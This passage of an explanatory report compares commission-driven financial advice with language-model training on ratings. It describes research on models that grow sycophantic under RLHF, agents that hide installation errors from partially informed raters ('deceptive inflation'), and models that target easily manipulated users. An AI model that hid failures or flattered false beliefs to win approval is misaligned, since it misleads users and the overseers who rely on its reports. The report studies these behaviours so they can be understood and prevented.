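# How approval-based rewards lead to manipulation: evidence from financial advice, sales and language models

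## How advisers, salespeople and language models are rewarded for approval

An approval-based reward depends on another person's favourable response, such as a purchase, a rating or a thumbs-up, and not on how things later turn out for that person. For example, a broker who sells a client an investment fund earns a commission when the client signs, and usually keeps it however the fund performs. Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a partly similar way. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more common. In both settings, good advice is one way to win approval, but misleading the client or user can also work.

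### Assent, satisfaction and outcome

An employer or a developer can base a reward on a client's assent, satisfaction or outcome. Assent means the client says yes, by buying a fund or opening an account. Satisfaction means she says she is pleased, on a survey form or with a thumbs-up. Outcome means she ends up better off.

Salespeople and advisers on commission are paid when a client agrees to buy, whether or not the client is satisfied, while a thumbs-up records satisfaction. A client may sign a contract just to end an exhausting meeting, and the salesperson still collects the commission. Another client may be delighted to hear that her savings are fine where they are, but a commissioned adviser earns nothing from the visit because she buys nothing. Users of a language model usually have nothing to sign, so they can enjoy an answer, rate it highly and never act on it.

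Commissions and thumbs-up ratings usually arrive before anyone can know the outcome. A client who learns that he cannot afford to retire at sixty may rate the meeting poorly but be grateful for it at seventy-five.

### How advisers and bank staff earn their money

US law does not define "financial adviser", the economist Mark Egan explained in *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), an interview for the American Economic Association. Most Americans who use the title are brokers, who mainly carry out transactions but also give advice. Others are investment adviser representatives, who owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interest first and is stricter than a duty to recommend something suitable. About half of brokers hold both registrations, so the same person can owe a client different duties in different roles. This report uses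 "adviser" for anyone who recommends financial products to clients, whatever their legal title.

Clients sometimes pay for advice directly. More often, according to Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, they pay indirectly, through commissions that product makers pass to the adviser. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in their review *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, point out that a broker on commission earns only when a client buys or sells something. The broker therefore earns nothing by advising a client not to trade, and earns more by selling a product that carries a larger commission.

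Registered investment advisers typically charge a percentage of the money they manage. They generally collect this fee whether or not the client trades, according to *Fees and Commissions*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The fee grows when the portfolio grows, so it is linked to outcomes, but only weakly. If an adviser charges 1% a year on a $200,000 portfolio, a decision that makes the client $10,000 richer adds $100 to the yearly fee, while a new client with the same savings adds $2,000. The adviser also loses income if the client withdraws money to pay off a mortgage. *Investment Advisers*, a US government guide for the public, warns that how these advisers make money creates some conflicts with the client's interests, even though the law requires them to act in the client's best interest.

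Kiplinger's *Pay Me Now* defines a fee-only adviser as one who is paid by the client and earns nothing from the sale of any product. The fee may be a flat charge or an hourly rate, for instance. An adviser paid by the hour earns the same whichever fund the client picks, even if she picks none. He still depends partly on her approval, because she has to hire him and come back. A salary makes his pay depend even less on whether any one client says yes, though an employer can restore that link by promoting the people who sell most.

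Bank branch staff often have a salary and a quota, meaning a sales target with a bonus for meeting it or a penalty, such as dismissal, for missing it. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the independent directors of the US bank Wells Fargo, describes one such scheme. Branch bankers first had to meet minimum requirements, which typically included a number of products sold per day and a level of daily profit. They could then earn bonuses in tiers labelled bronze, silver, gold and, in some years, platinum. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker could earn $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 for about eleven and $800 for thirteen. A few extra sales late in the quarter could therefore be worth hundreds of dollars to a banker just short of a threshold, but nothing to one who had just passed it.

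The same plan included a bonus for a customer-experience score, so it rewarded some customer satisfaction as well as a good deal of getting customers to agree to products. From 2010, district managers also risked a smaller bonus if they didn't keep up the share of new accounts that customers put money into (85% that year), which was a rough measure of whether customers had wanted the accounts. But after 2010 the bank also aligned performance ratings with the sales goals, and many employees believed that their future at the bank depended on how much they sold.

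Any account of quota pay should include the threat of dismissal. The CFPB's *Detecting and Preventing Consumer Harm from Production Incentives* (2016), a bulletin from the US consumer finance regulator, treated pay levels and continued employment as parts of the same incentive. The CFPB withdrew the bulletin in May 2025. A narrower rule applies to securities. According to the SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest*, a staff bulletin from the securities regulator, brokers must eliminate contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling specific securities, or types of security, within a limited period. That wording does not cover targets for opening bank accounts.

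### Why clients struggle to judge advice

Clients often cannot tell good advice from bad, so rewarding their approval may not reward quality. Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers often cannot verify its quality even after using it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute this difficulty to the seller's better information. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples, and financial advice poses the same problem over a longer period.

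A client who puts $10,000 into a fund that returns 6% a year after charges has about $32,100 after twenty years. In an otherwise identical fund that charges one percentage point more, she would have about $26,500. The higher charge would cost her about $5,500, but her statement would still show that her money had more than doubled. In any single year, market swings almost completely hide a one-point difference. Reuter and Schoar note that most financial advice concerns long-term problems such as saving for retirement, where both households and researchers are slow to learn whether the advice was good. They add that judging whether an adviser harmed a client requires knowing what the client would have done without the adviser, which often nobody knows.

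Advisers' pay rarely depends on outcomes, partly because a contract needs a result that a court could check. Inderst and Ottaviani doubt that a client's eventual benefit from a product is verifiable enough to support a claim. A sale is easier to check because it is recorded on the day.

Advisers also cannot simply ignore approval. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) argue in *The Market for Financial Advice* that when demand does not sufficiently reward quality, even well-meaning advisers may have to give up a low-fee strategy because they would have too few clients to stay in business at that fee.

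### How a language model learns from ratings

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, then train it on examples of good answers. They use ratings in the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and update it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The "reward" is a number that determines how training changes the model, and it can do this without the model wanting the reward or knowing about it.

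The number usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so developers often build a reward model: a second model that learns to predict human ratings and whose predictions then serve as the reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compare two responses to the same conversation and rank them by how engaging they are. The reward model gives the responses scores *a* and *b*, and takes the probability that the annotator prefers the first to be

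1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that an annotator will prefer either one. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices annotators made. It can then score responses that no person has read.

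Companies hire annotators to judge responses, normally under written guidelines, and the annotators have no stake in the conversation. User feedback comes from people who use the model for their own purposes and press a thumbs-up, send a heart or carry on typing. In financial advice, the annotator would be an assessor reading a transcript and the user would be the client. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another project at Meta, argue that annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. But user feedback is sparse (about one message in a thousand received a heart in their data), it is a yes or no without reasons, and some of it is adversarial.

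To turn user feedback into a reward, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the chance that a response would receive a heart. They call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. The heart is an imperfect measure of the user's satisfaction, which is itself an imperfect measure of the outcome. Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on answers that carry a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a method of this kind, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not side-by-side comparisons. The developer collects labelled conversations with the current model, trains on them, and repeats the process with the new model.

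In practice, companies combine these sources. At Meta, Nie and colleagues based their main reward on annotators' rankings because they found user signals noisy. They tried several user signals and kept two to help choose training examples: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Continuing is closer to assent than to satisfaction, since an annoyed user may also send another message. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal.

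Users, somewhat like clients, can find it hard to judge quality. Williams and colleagues point out that users may rate an answer long before its bad effects appear, and may not see everything the model did. If a chatbot tries to book a flight and fails, the user knows only what the chatbot reports.

### Manipulation, catering, steering and honest error

Suppose a 58-year-old client has $100,000 to invest. Her adviser would earn a $5,000 commission for selling her an annuity, an insurance contract that pays a regular income, but only $500 for selling her an index fund, which tracks the market at low cost.

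| Term | Meaning | In the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Influencing someone's choice or rating by misleading them or exploiting a weakness | She still dreads another market crash. He dwells on the last one until she signs. |
| Deception | Causing a belief that one knows to be false | He tells her she can withdraw her money from the annuity at any time without charge, and knows that she cannot. |
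| Catering | Endorsing what a client already believes or wants, even when it is wrong, because agreement wins approval | She is sure that last year's best fund will win again. He knows better and praises her judgement. |
| Steering | Directing a client towards the product that pays the adviser more | He recommends the annuity because of the $5,000. |
| Honest error | Giving bad advice in the sincere belief that it is good | He recommends an expensive fund that he expects to beat the market, and holds it himself. |

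These categories overlap. Deception is one form of manipulation and selective omission is another, as when the adviser describes the annuity's guaranteed income but not the charge for early withdrawal. Steering is defined by what the client ends up choosing, so an adviser can steer without saying anything false. Catering by a language model is called sycophancy. In studying human advisers, Mullainathan and colleagues ask whether they correct their clients' misconceptions or reinforce them.

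Two further terms describe the recommendation itself, whether or not the adviser made it in good faith. Advice is unsuitable if it does not fit the client's needs and circumstances, as when an adviser recommends a ten-year contract to someone who needs the money next spring. A dominated product is worse for the client than an available alternative in every respect that matters, such as an index fund that charges twice the fee of an otherwise identical one.

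Some clients are easier to mislead than others. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means, including misleading them. Targeting means manipulating only the people it works on and behaving well with the rest. For example, a salesman might tell frightening stories to a recent widow but give a retired accountant a sober comparison of fees.

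### Changing only the reward

An outsider can rarely tell steering from honest error after a single meeting, because the client leaves with the same expensive product either way. One can tell them apart by changing only the reward and checking whether the adviser's behaviour changes. If he switches from the annuity to the index fund once both products pay him $500, the commission was the reason for his recommendation, but if he recommends the annuity just as often, it was not.

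Comparing commissioned advisers with fee-only ones is a weaker version of this test. The two jobs may attract different people and different clients, so a gap in the quality of advice may not be caused by pay. In a mystery-shopper audit, trained people pose as clients and record the advice they get. This standardizes how the clients behave, but the researchers don't assign the advisers' pay. A controlled comparison is much easier to arrange with language models, since a developer can train two copies of one model on the same prompts with different rewards.

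A positive result shows that the reward changed the behaviour, but it does not establish intent. An adviser who earns more from annuities may gradually come to believe in them and sell them sincerely. His sincerity makes little difference to the client, but it matters a good deal to a regulator, because a rule against lying will not stop an adviser who believes what he says, while a change in his pay might.

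## What economic and learning theory predict

An adviser who earns only when a client says yes has to weigh what each sale pays against how likely the client is to agree. This trade-off alone distinguishes steering, where the adviser pushes the product that pays more, from catering, where the adviser recommends what the client is already inclined to accept. Economists have extended this model to include an employer who sets the pay and a client who may or may not realise that the pay influences the advice. Learning theorists have asked when training a language model on approval leads to similar behaviour.

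### An adviser's choice between two products

Suppose a suitable product pays the adviser 100, and half of his clients accept it when he recommends it. An unsuitable product pays 500, and 40% accept it. He earns an average of 50 each time he recommends the suitable product and 200 each time he recommends the unsuitable one, so an adviser who cares only about money will recommend the unsuitable one.

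A penalty can change his choice. Suppose he keeps the commission but pays 2,000 whenever someone detects a bad sale. If the chance of detection is *d*, recommending the unsuitable product earns him 0.4 × (500 − 2,000*d*) on average. This falls to 50, the same as for the suitable product, when *d* reaches 18.75%. If the only penalty is losing the 500 commission, *d* has to reach 75%, which is hard to achieve when clients often cannot recognise bad advice years later.

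Equal commissions also work here. If both products pay 300, the adviser can expect 150 from the suitable one and 120 from the unsuitable one, so he recommends the suitable one without any threat. But this depends on the suitable product being easier to sell. If a client arrives wanting the unsuitable product, and would accept the suitable one 30% of the time and the unsuitable one 60% of the time, the adviser can expect 90 and 180, so he recommends the unsuitable one. Equal commissions remove the incentive to steer clients toward the product that pays more, but he still gains by catering to what they already want.

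To change the adviser's recommendation to this client, his employer would have to pay him more than twice as much for selling the suitable product. The employer would need to know which product suits her, but relies on the adviser to find that out. A penalty of 2,000 would need a detection rate of only 7.5%, but clients who got what they asked for may rarely complain. An hourly fee would largely remove both temptations.

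An adviser can have a reason to pander even if he mostly wants what the client wants. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the client's preferences, except that he ignores the value to her of rejecting every option. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he favours options that look better to her, even when another would be better for both of them.

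### Why employers pay for sales

Employers could avoid much of this by paying a salary. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when they should. In its model, a worker divides his effort among several tasks, some of which his employer can measure better than others. The employer pays him a fixed amount plus a rate for measured performance. On salary alone, he is happy to do a certain amount of work and will divide it among the tasks however the employer asks.

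In their clearest result, a job is worthless unless the worker puts some effort into a task that nobody can measure. For example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but may be unable to measure his attention to detail. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, any reward for finishing on time draws all his paid effort away from careful work. The best contract then has no incentive pay, even if the builder does not mind risk. In financial advice, a firm can easily measure an adviser's sales but not the work of learning what a client needs.

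When the tasks compete less completely, some incentive pay may be worthwhile. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best rate for the measured task is

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is how much of the unmeasured task each extra hour of the measured one displaces. Suppose an hour of selling is worth $100 to a firm, an hour of learning about clients is worth $160, and each extra hour of selling displaces half an hour of learning. The firm should pay $20 per hour of selling, not $100. If selling displaced three quarters of an hour, the rate would be −$20, so the firm would do best to discourage selling.

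Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits their theory, but the evidence is indirect because it does not show how customers fared. Their model also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, so it leaves out bonus thresholds, even though sales records show that salespeople respond to them.

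A salary is less effective when the job includes work that few people would do without a reward, such as finding customers. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Misselling through Agents*, study a salesperson who must both find customers and advise them. If he sells nothing, his firm cannot tell whether he was idle or found a customer and honestly told her not to buy. The firm must therefore pay for sales to get him to look for customers, which tempts him to recommend the product to everyone he finds.

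The salesperson has imperfect information about whether the product suits each customer. He recommends it only if the signs are good enough, and Inderst and Ottaviani call this threshold his suitability standard. He earns a salary *w* if he makes no sale and *w* + *b* if he does, but nothing if the firm discovers that the sale was a bad one. Consider a customer who is exactly at his threshold. If the product has a chance *u* of being wrong for her, and the firm detects a share *d* of bad sales, he is indifferent between selling and not selling when

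(1 − *du*)(*w* + *b*) = *w*.

If *u* is 40% and *d* is 25%, he has a 10% chance of losing all his pay, and a commission of about 11% of his salary makes up for that risk. A larger commission would lower his standard. If the firm detected half of all bad sales, it could pay a commission of 25% of his salary without lowering the standard.

In this model, the standard rises with the chance of detection and with the penalty the firm expects to pay for a bad sale. It falls when customers become harder to find, because the firm then has to offer a bigger reward for each sale. The firm sets a lower standard than an owner who sold the product personally would, because enforcing a higher one would require paying the salesperson more. For the same reason, it tolerates some sales on which it expects to lose money.

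One remedy is to divide the job. For instance, a bank can attract customers with advertising and have its branch staff only advise them. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that employers should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another.

### Telling evaluators what they already believe

Penalties for bad advice work only if someone eventually finds out that the advice was bad. Prendergast (1993) shows in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that evaluating workers subjectively gives them an incentive to conform to their supervisors' opinions.

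*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A manager wants to estimate a number, such as the best price for a product. She has a rough guess, and an employee can produce a better estimate if he works at it. Nobody will learn the right answer, so she pays him more the closer his estimate is to hers. This is sensible if he does not know her guess, because careful research brings his estimate closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to her guess. But if his research points to 60 and he learns that she guessed 40, he earns most by reporting 40, and the firm gains nothing from his research.

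Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. The pressure to conform wastes resources even when workers do not mind risk, and it probably leads firms to centralise more decisions.

A post on Overcoming Bias objects that a manager in this position should hide her opinion until the last moment, whereas real managers with yes-men usually make theirs clear. It suggests that these managers want to display dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection is fair when the theory is applied to offices, but openly stated opinions make catering more likely in financial advice. Clients often say what they want at the start of a meeting, and users of language models often include their beliefs in their questions. Neither group is trying to design a pay scheme that rewards honest research. Mystery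 shoppers have observed catering among insurance agents in India.

### When commissions can improve advice

Commissions can also encourage an adviser to learn more about a client, according to Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 2012. The client chooses between a basic product and a premium one that suits only a minority of clients. The adviser has to spend effort to find out which suits her. He earns a commission *t* if she buys the premium product, and bears a cost *L* if she ends up with the wrong one, perhaps through a fine or lost business. He recommends the premium product when his estimate of the chance that it suits her is above

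*q*\* = 1/2 − *t*/(2*L*).

With no commission, the cutoff is 50%. If *L* is 1,000 and the commission is 400, it falls to 30%. At a commission of 1,000 or more, he recommends the premium product to everyone. He then has no reason to learn about the client, because nothing he learned would change his advice.

Suppose the premium product suits 20% of clients. An adviser without a commission can recommend the basic product to everyone and be right four times out of five. Investigating a client is worthwhile only if he might learn enough to raise his estimate that the premium product is suitable from 20% to above 50%. With a commission of 400, his estimate only needs to reach 30%, so an investigation is more likely to change his advice and he puts more effort into it. His effort is highest at a commission of 600, where the cutoff is 20%, and declines at higher commissions.

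The commission also biases his advice, but a small bias shifts only clients just below the 50% cutoff to the premium product. These clients are almost equally likely to be better off with either product, so the switch does them little harm on average. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore find that a small commission increases the overall chance of a suitable purchase. The argument holds only if advisers face real consequences for bad advice, and it doesn't justify commissions on dominated products, which suit nobody and so leave the adviser nothing useful to learn.

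How much clients lose also depends on whether they are "wary" or "naive". Wary clients may not see the commission, but they infer from a high price that there probably is one and allow for its effect on the advice. They pay no more than the advice and product are worth to them on average, and the resulting contracts maximize the total benefit to the adviser, the product maker and the client. Naive clients believe that the adviser considers only what suits them.

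Naive clients underestimate how often they will buy the premium product. Suppose a naive client thinks there is a 20% chance that her adviser will recommend it, but the true chance is 60%. If its price rises by $100, she expects to pay $20 more on average, so a $20 cut in the adviser's upfront fee keeps her willing to come. She will actually pay $60 more on average, so the firms gain $40 after the fee cut. They can repeat this until the upfront fee is zero. Inderst and Ottaviani offer this as one reason advice so often appears to be free.

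The best policy depends on whether clients are wary or naive. If clients are wary, banning commissions makes a suitable purchase less likely and leaves clients no better off. If clients are naive and advisers lose little by giving bad advice, either a ban or mandatory disclosure helps. Disclosure is better overall in this model, but only because Inderst and Ottaviani assume that it turns naive clients into wary ones. A client who reads about the commission and follows the advice anyway would still be naive in their sense. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models product makers competing for an adviser's recommendation, and finds that disclosure rules and caps on commissions can have unintended effects on welfare.

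### When training on ratings amplifies sycophancy

A thumbs-up is worth the same whichever answer earns it, much like a level commission. Training a language model on approval might therefore be expected to produce sycophancy but not steering. Whether it does depends on what people approve of. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition for training with a reward model, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

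They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. In their idealised version of training, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to

e^(*βr*),

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Sycophancy on a prompt increases if, and only if, the average of e^(*βr*) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Both averages give more weight to answers that the language model was already likely to write. When training is weak, the condition becomes simpler: sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

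For example, suppose a language model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. If answers that agree score 1 and answers that correct the belief score 0, training with *β* = 1 raises this rate to 54%, and *β* = 2 raises it to 76%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, *β* = 2 would raise the rate to 7%. Training amplifies behaviour the model already shows, so a model that almost always corrects a mistake is fairly safe from mild pressure to agree.

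Strong training can reverse the effect of weak training. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while a tenth of agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0. Correcting answers have the higher average, so weak training reduces sycophancy. But at *β* = 1, the few agreeing answers that score 5 outweigh all the others and sycophancy increases, which a developer who checked only average rewards would miss.

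Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters who compared the answers. The gap depends on the average log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one, which gives extra weight to strong preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerously wrong. Although they lean towards agreement in most pairs, a reward model that fits their choices will score correcting answers higher on average.

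To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, which supports the theory's prediction about direction. The 30–40% figure is less informative about ordinary use, because the researchers instructed a language model to agree or to correct, and it might not have written those answers otherwise.

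Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because people who make a mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. They did not test this. If they are right, user feedback is riskier than ratings from independent annotators. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, and prove that a penalty of the right size stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

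### When raters see only part of the work

A rater who doesn't want agreement can still reward the wrong behaviour if she can't see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did and bases her feedback on what she believes about the rest. Ordinary RLHF then rewards the agent for how good its work looks to her.

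Suppose an agent tries to install some software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A visible failure is worth −5 to the user, and a hidden one is worth −6 because she also loses the error message. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. She therefore values an empty log at −1.2, so the agent scores better by hiding the error. Showing it would score better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of a similar case, the agent switched from hiding errors to behaving openly at exactly the level of suspicion that their theory predicted.

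In "deceptive inflation", an agent looks better by making the rater overestimate its work by more than the best possible agent would. A rater who is too suspicious creates a different problem, "overjustification", in which the agent does worse work to prove that it is working. For example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so an agent facing a suspicious user fills the log with detail she does not want to read.

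In an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons compared the two to a child's ways of avoiding housework. The child can sweep dirt under the couch, or keep carrying the broom past his parents while they try to watch television. Emmons explained that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately leaves out what the agent knows or intends. Trial and error alone can produce the behavior.

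Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is truly best, an agent fully optimised with RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It does not show how serious either problem will be. The difference between what looks best and what is best disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasons perfectly from that. This is similar to the wary client's reasoning about commissions, but it requires more of the rater.

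Developers could instead correct for what the rater believes about the events she cannot see. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this correction produced the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those to luck. They gave the training procedure the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for real people. Even with exact beliefs, the feedback may not contain enough information to infer what the rater wants. If a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed errors, developers cannot tell from her ratings how much she minds the suppression.

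### Testable predictions

1. Advisers recommend a product to more clients whom it does not suit when it pays them more than the alternatives, and equal pay reduces this.
2. Under equal pay, the same client gets different advice depending on which product she says she wants.
3. Rewarding sales more steeply, including by dismissing staff who miss a quota, increases bad sales. More detection and heavier penalties reduce them.
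4. Disclosing a commission improves clients' choices only if they become more sceptical of the advice.
5. Banning commissions reduces steering, but it may also lead advisers to investigate less and recommend fewer specialised products to the clients who need them.
6. Training a language model on approval increases sycophancy where the reward favours agreement and reduces it where the reward favours correction. Sycophancy increases more when users rate answers to their own questions.
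7. AI agents hide more failures when their raters cannot see the whole task and are not suspicious enough.

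## Mystery-shopper audits of financial advice

Two of these predictions are that, within a single meeting, an adviser will recommend products that pay him more and will lean towards whatever the client says she wants. Researchers have tested both by sending mystery shoppers to advisers in Boston, India and Hong Kong, and have run a similar audit on savings accounts and loans in Ghana, Mexico and Peru.

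### How an audit works

Records of real meetings are hard to interpret because clients differ. If confident clients end up with riskier investments, their advisers may have pushed those investments, or the clients may have asked for them. In an audit, the researchers write the client's story. They might give every shopper the same savings and the same wish to invest for retirement, and vary only whether she says she likes index funds. They then randomly assign each adviser one version of the story. With enough visits, the two groups of advisers are alike on average, so a clear difference in their advice must come from what the client said.

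One visit is weak evidence that an adviser is tailoring advice to the client's opinion, since an adviser who recommends an expensive fund may recommend it to everyone. But if advisers recommend the fund to 60% of shoppers who express no opinion and only 30% of those who mention index funds, the client's opinion is affecting the advice.

Audits rely on shoppers' reports, and shoppers who expect to be cheated may remember a meeting as worse than it was. In Boston, shoppers had 24 hours to complete an online survey, according to *Redefining "Suitable" Financial Advice* (2018), a brief by ideas42, a behavioural research organisation that worked on the audit. Giné and Mazer took stronger precautions, according to the working-paper version of their *Financial (Dis-)Information*. They did not tell their shoppers the study's purpose, and in Ghana and Mexico they checked each questionnaire against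 a hidden recording.

### Four portfolios in Boston

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent shoppers on 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. The advisers worked at banks, brokerages and advisory firms accessible to ordinary savers, and they normally earned fees from sales regardless of how the portfolio later performed. Each shopper presented one of four portfolios, which ideas42 classifies by whose interests they serve.

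| What the client holds | What she has in mind | Good for her? | Good for the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in a sector that did well last year | Buying more recent winners | No | Yes |
| 30% in her employer's shares | Buying more of them | No | No |
| Diversified, low-fee index funds | Staying with index funds | Yes | No |
| Cash (the control group) | Taking more risk for a higher return | Yes | Yes |

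Switching into last year's best-performing investments tends to lower a client's returns, but each switch can earn the adviser a fee. A client with a lot of her savings in her employer's shares could lose her job and those savings at the same time. Her adviser earns nothing while she holds the shares, so both gain if she sells.

The first three portfolios help distinguish good advice from catering and steering. An adviser who put his clients first would encourage only the index investor to carry on. An adviser who catered would encourage all three clients, and one who steered would encourage only the client chasing past returns.

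The results look most like steering. In an analysis of 204 visits reported in Schoar's lecture slides, *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (2025), advisers were 28 percentage points less likely to encourage index investors to put more into their existing strategy than to encourage clients who chased returns, and 40 points more likely to discourage them. Advisers were also 17 points less likely to encourage clients with company shares than those chasing returns. These estimates are imprecise (the first has a margin of error of about 22 points either way), but an adviser who put clients first would have encouraged index investors more than return chasers and discouraged them less.

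Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions. In about half, they pushed actively managed funds, whose managers charge more to try to beat the market. Schoar and her colleagues later enlarged the audit to 456 visits in Boston and New York. Advisers recommended index funds in 10% of those visits and active funds in 50%.

Many Boston advisers praised the client's strategy and then advised her to change it. This combines catering with steering, since praise may make a client more willing to trust the advice that follows. The praise might also be ordinary politeness, and there is no way to tell from the audit which it was.

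Advisers were also indirect about fees, playing them down without lying. For example, an adviser can truthfully describe a 1.5% charge as normal for an active fund and not mention that an index fund might charge a tenth as much. In the enlarged audit, advisers brought up fees unprompted in 60% of visits, so counting how often they mentioned fees would make them look more open than they were.

None of this broke the rules, according to ideas42. Brokers had to give suitable advice, and an expensive fund could count as suitable even when a cheaper one would have left the client better off.

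The researchers judged advice by the view, common in finance research, that an average investor should hold cheap index funds. This standard is open to dispute. Part of an active fund's fee may pay for the adviser's time, which an index fund's fee would not cover. A nervous saver who would otherwise leave her money in cash might do better with an expensive fund and an adviser to reassure her. This defence is weaker when an adviser told a client to move out of a cheap, diversified portfolio she already held. Some advisers may also have been honestly mistaken.

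### Agreeing with a mistaken client

In the Boston study, each portfolio determined the client's opinion, her interests and the adviser's interests together. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) separated some of these factors in experiments with life insurance agents in India, reported in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*.

The two main policies the agents could sell were term and whole-life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period, such as 25 years. Whole-life insurance pays out whenever he dies and also builds up savings, so it costs much more. Anagol and colleagues treat whole-life as a dominated product because a client can buy term insurance, save the difference and end up with more.

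Suppose a customer buys a whole-life policy that costs 20,000 rupees a year for 25 years. It pays 500,000 rupees at death, plus 16,000 for each year since he bought it. Term insurance for the same 500,000 costs 2,000 a year, so he could buy that instead and put the other 18,000 a year in a deposit account at 7%. If he dies after ten years, his family gets 660,000 from the whole-life policy, or about 749,000 from the term policy and savings. If he is still alive after 25 years, the term policy has expired, but he has about 1.14 million in savings. The whole-life policy would pay his family 900,000 if he died then. The term policy plus savings is also worth more in every year between those two dates.

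Agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, dominated policies that paid them high commissions. They also seemed to focus more on getting the largest premium a client would pay than on how much cover he needed. In the example above, a client who needed a million rupees of cover could buy it for 4,000 rupees a year with term insurance. If he spent 20,000 on whole-life insurance instead, the agent would collect commission on five times the premium, but the client's family would start with half the cover.

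The arithmetic holds only if the client saves the difference. Someone who would otherwise spend it might benefit from a policy that makes him pay every year. The researchers therefore varied the client's needs separately from his beliefs. Some shoppers needed only to protect their families, while others also wanted help with saving. Within each group, some said they had heard that term insurance was good, and others said they had heard this about whole-life insurance.

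Agents leaned towards the product the client already favoured, even when it did not fit the needs he had described and even when the more suitable product paid a larger commission. For example, some clients believed in term insurance but described needs that pointed to whole-life. Agents would have earned more by correcting them, but the clients' belief still made agents more likely to recommend term.

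Agreeing with clients can still earn agents more if clients are much likelier to buy what they already want. For example, a 70% chance of earning 800 rupees by agreeing is worth more on average than a 10% chance of earning 5,000 by arguing. The experiment did not measure these chances, so it does not show whether agents made this calculation or found it awkward to contradict a client.

Anagol and colleagues surveyed agents afterwards and concluded that both commissions and limited product knowledge contributed to the poor advice. But ignorance alone would not explain why agents switched to recommending other high-commission products when India required them to disclose their commission on one.

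### Costs that staff leave out

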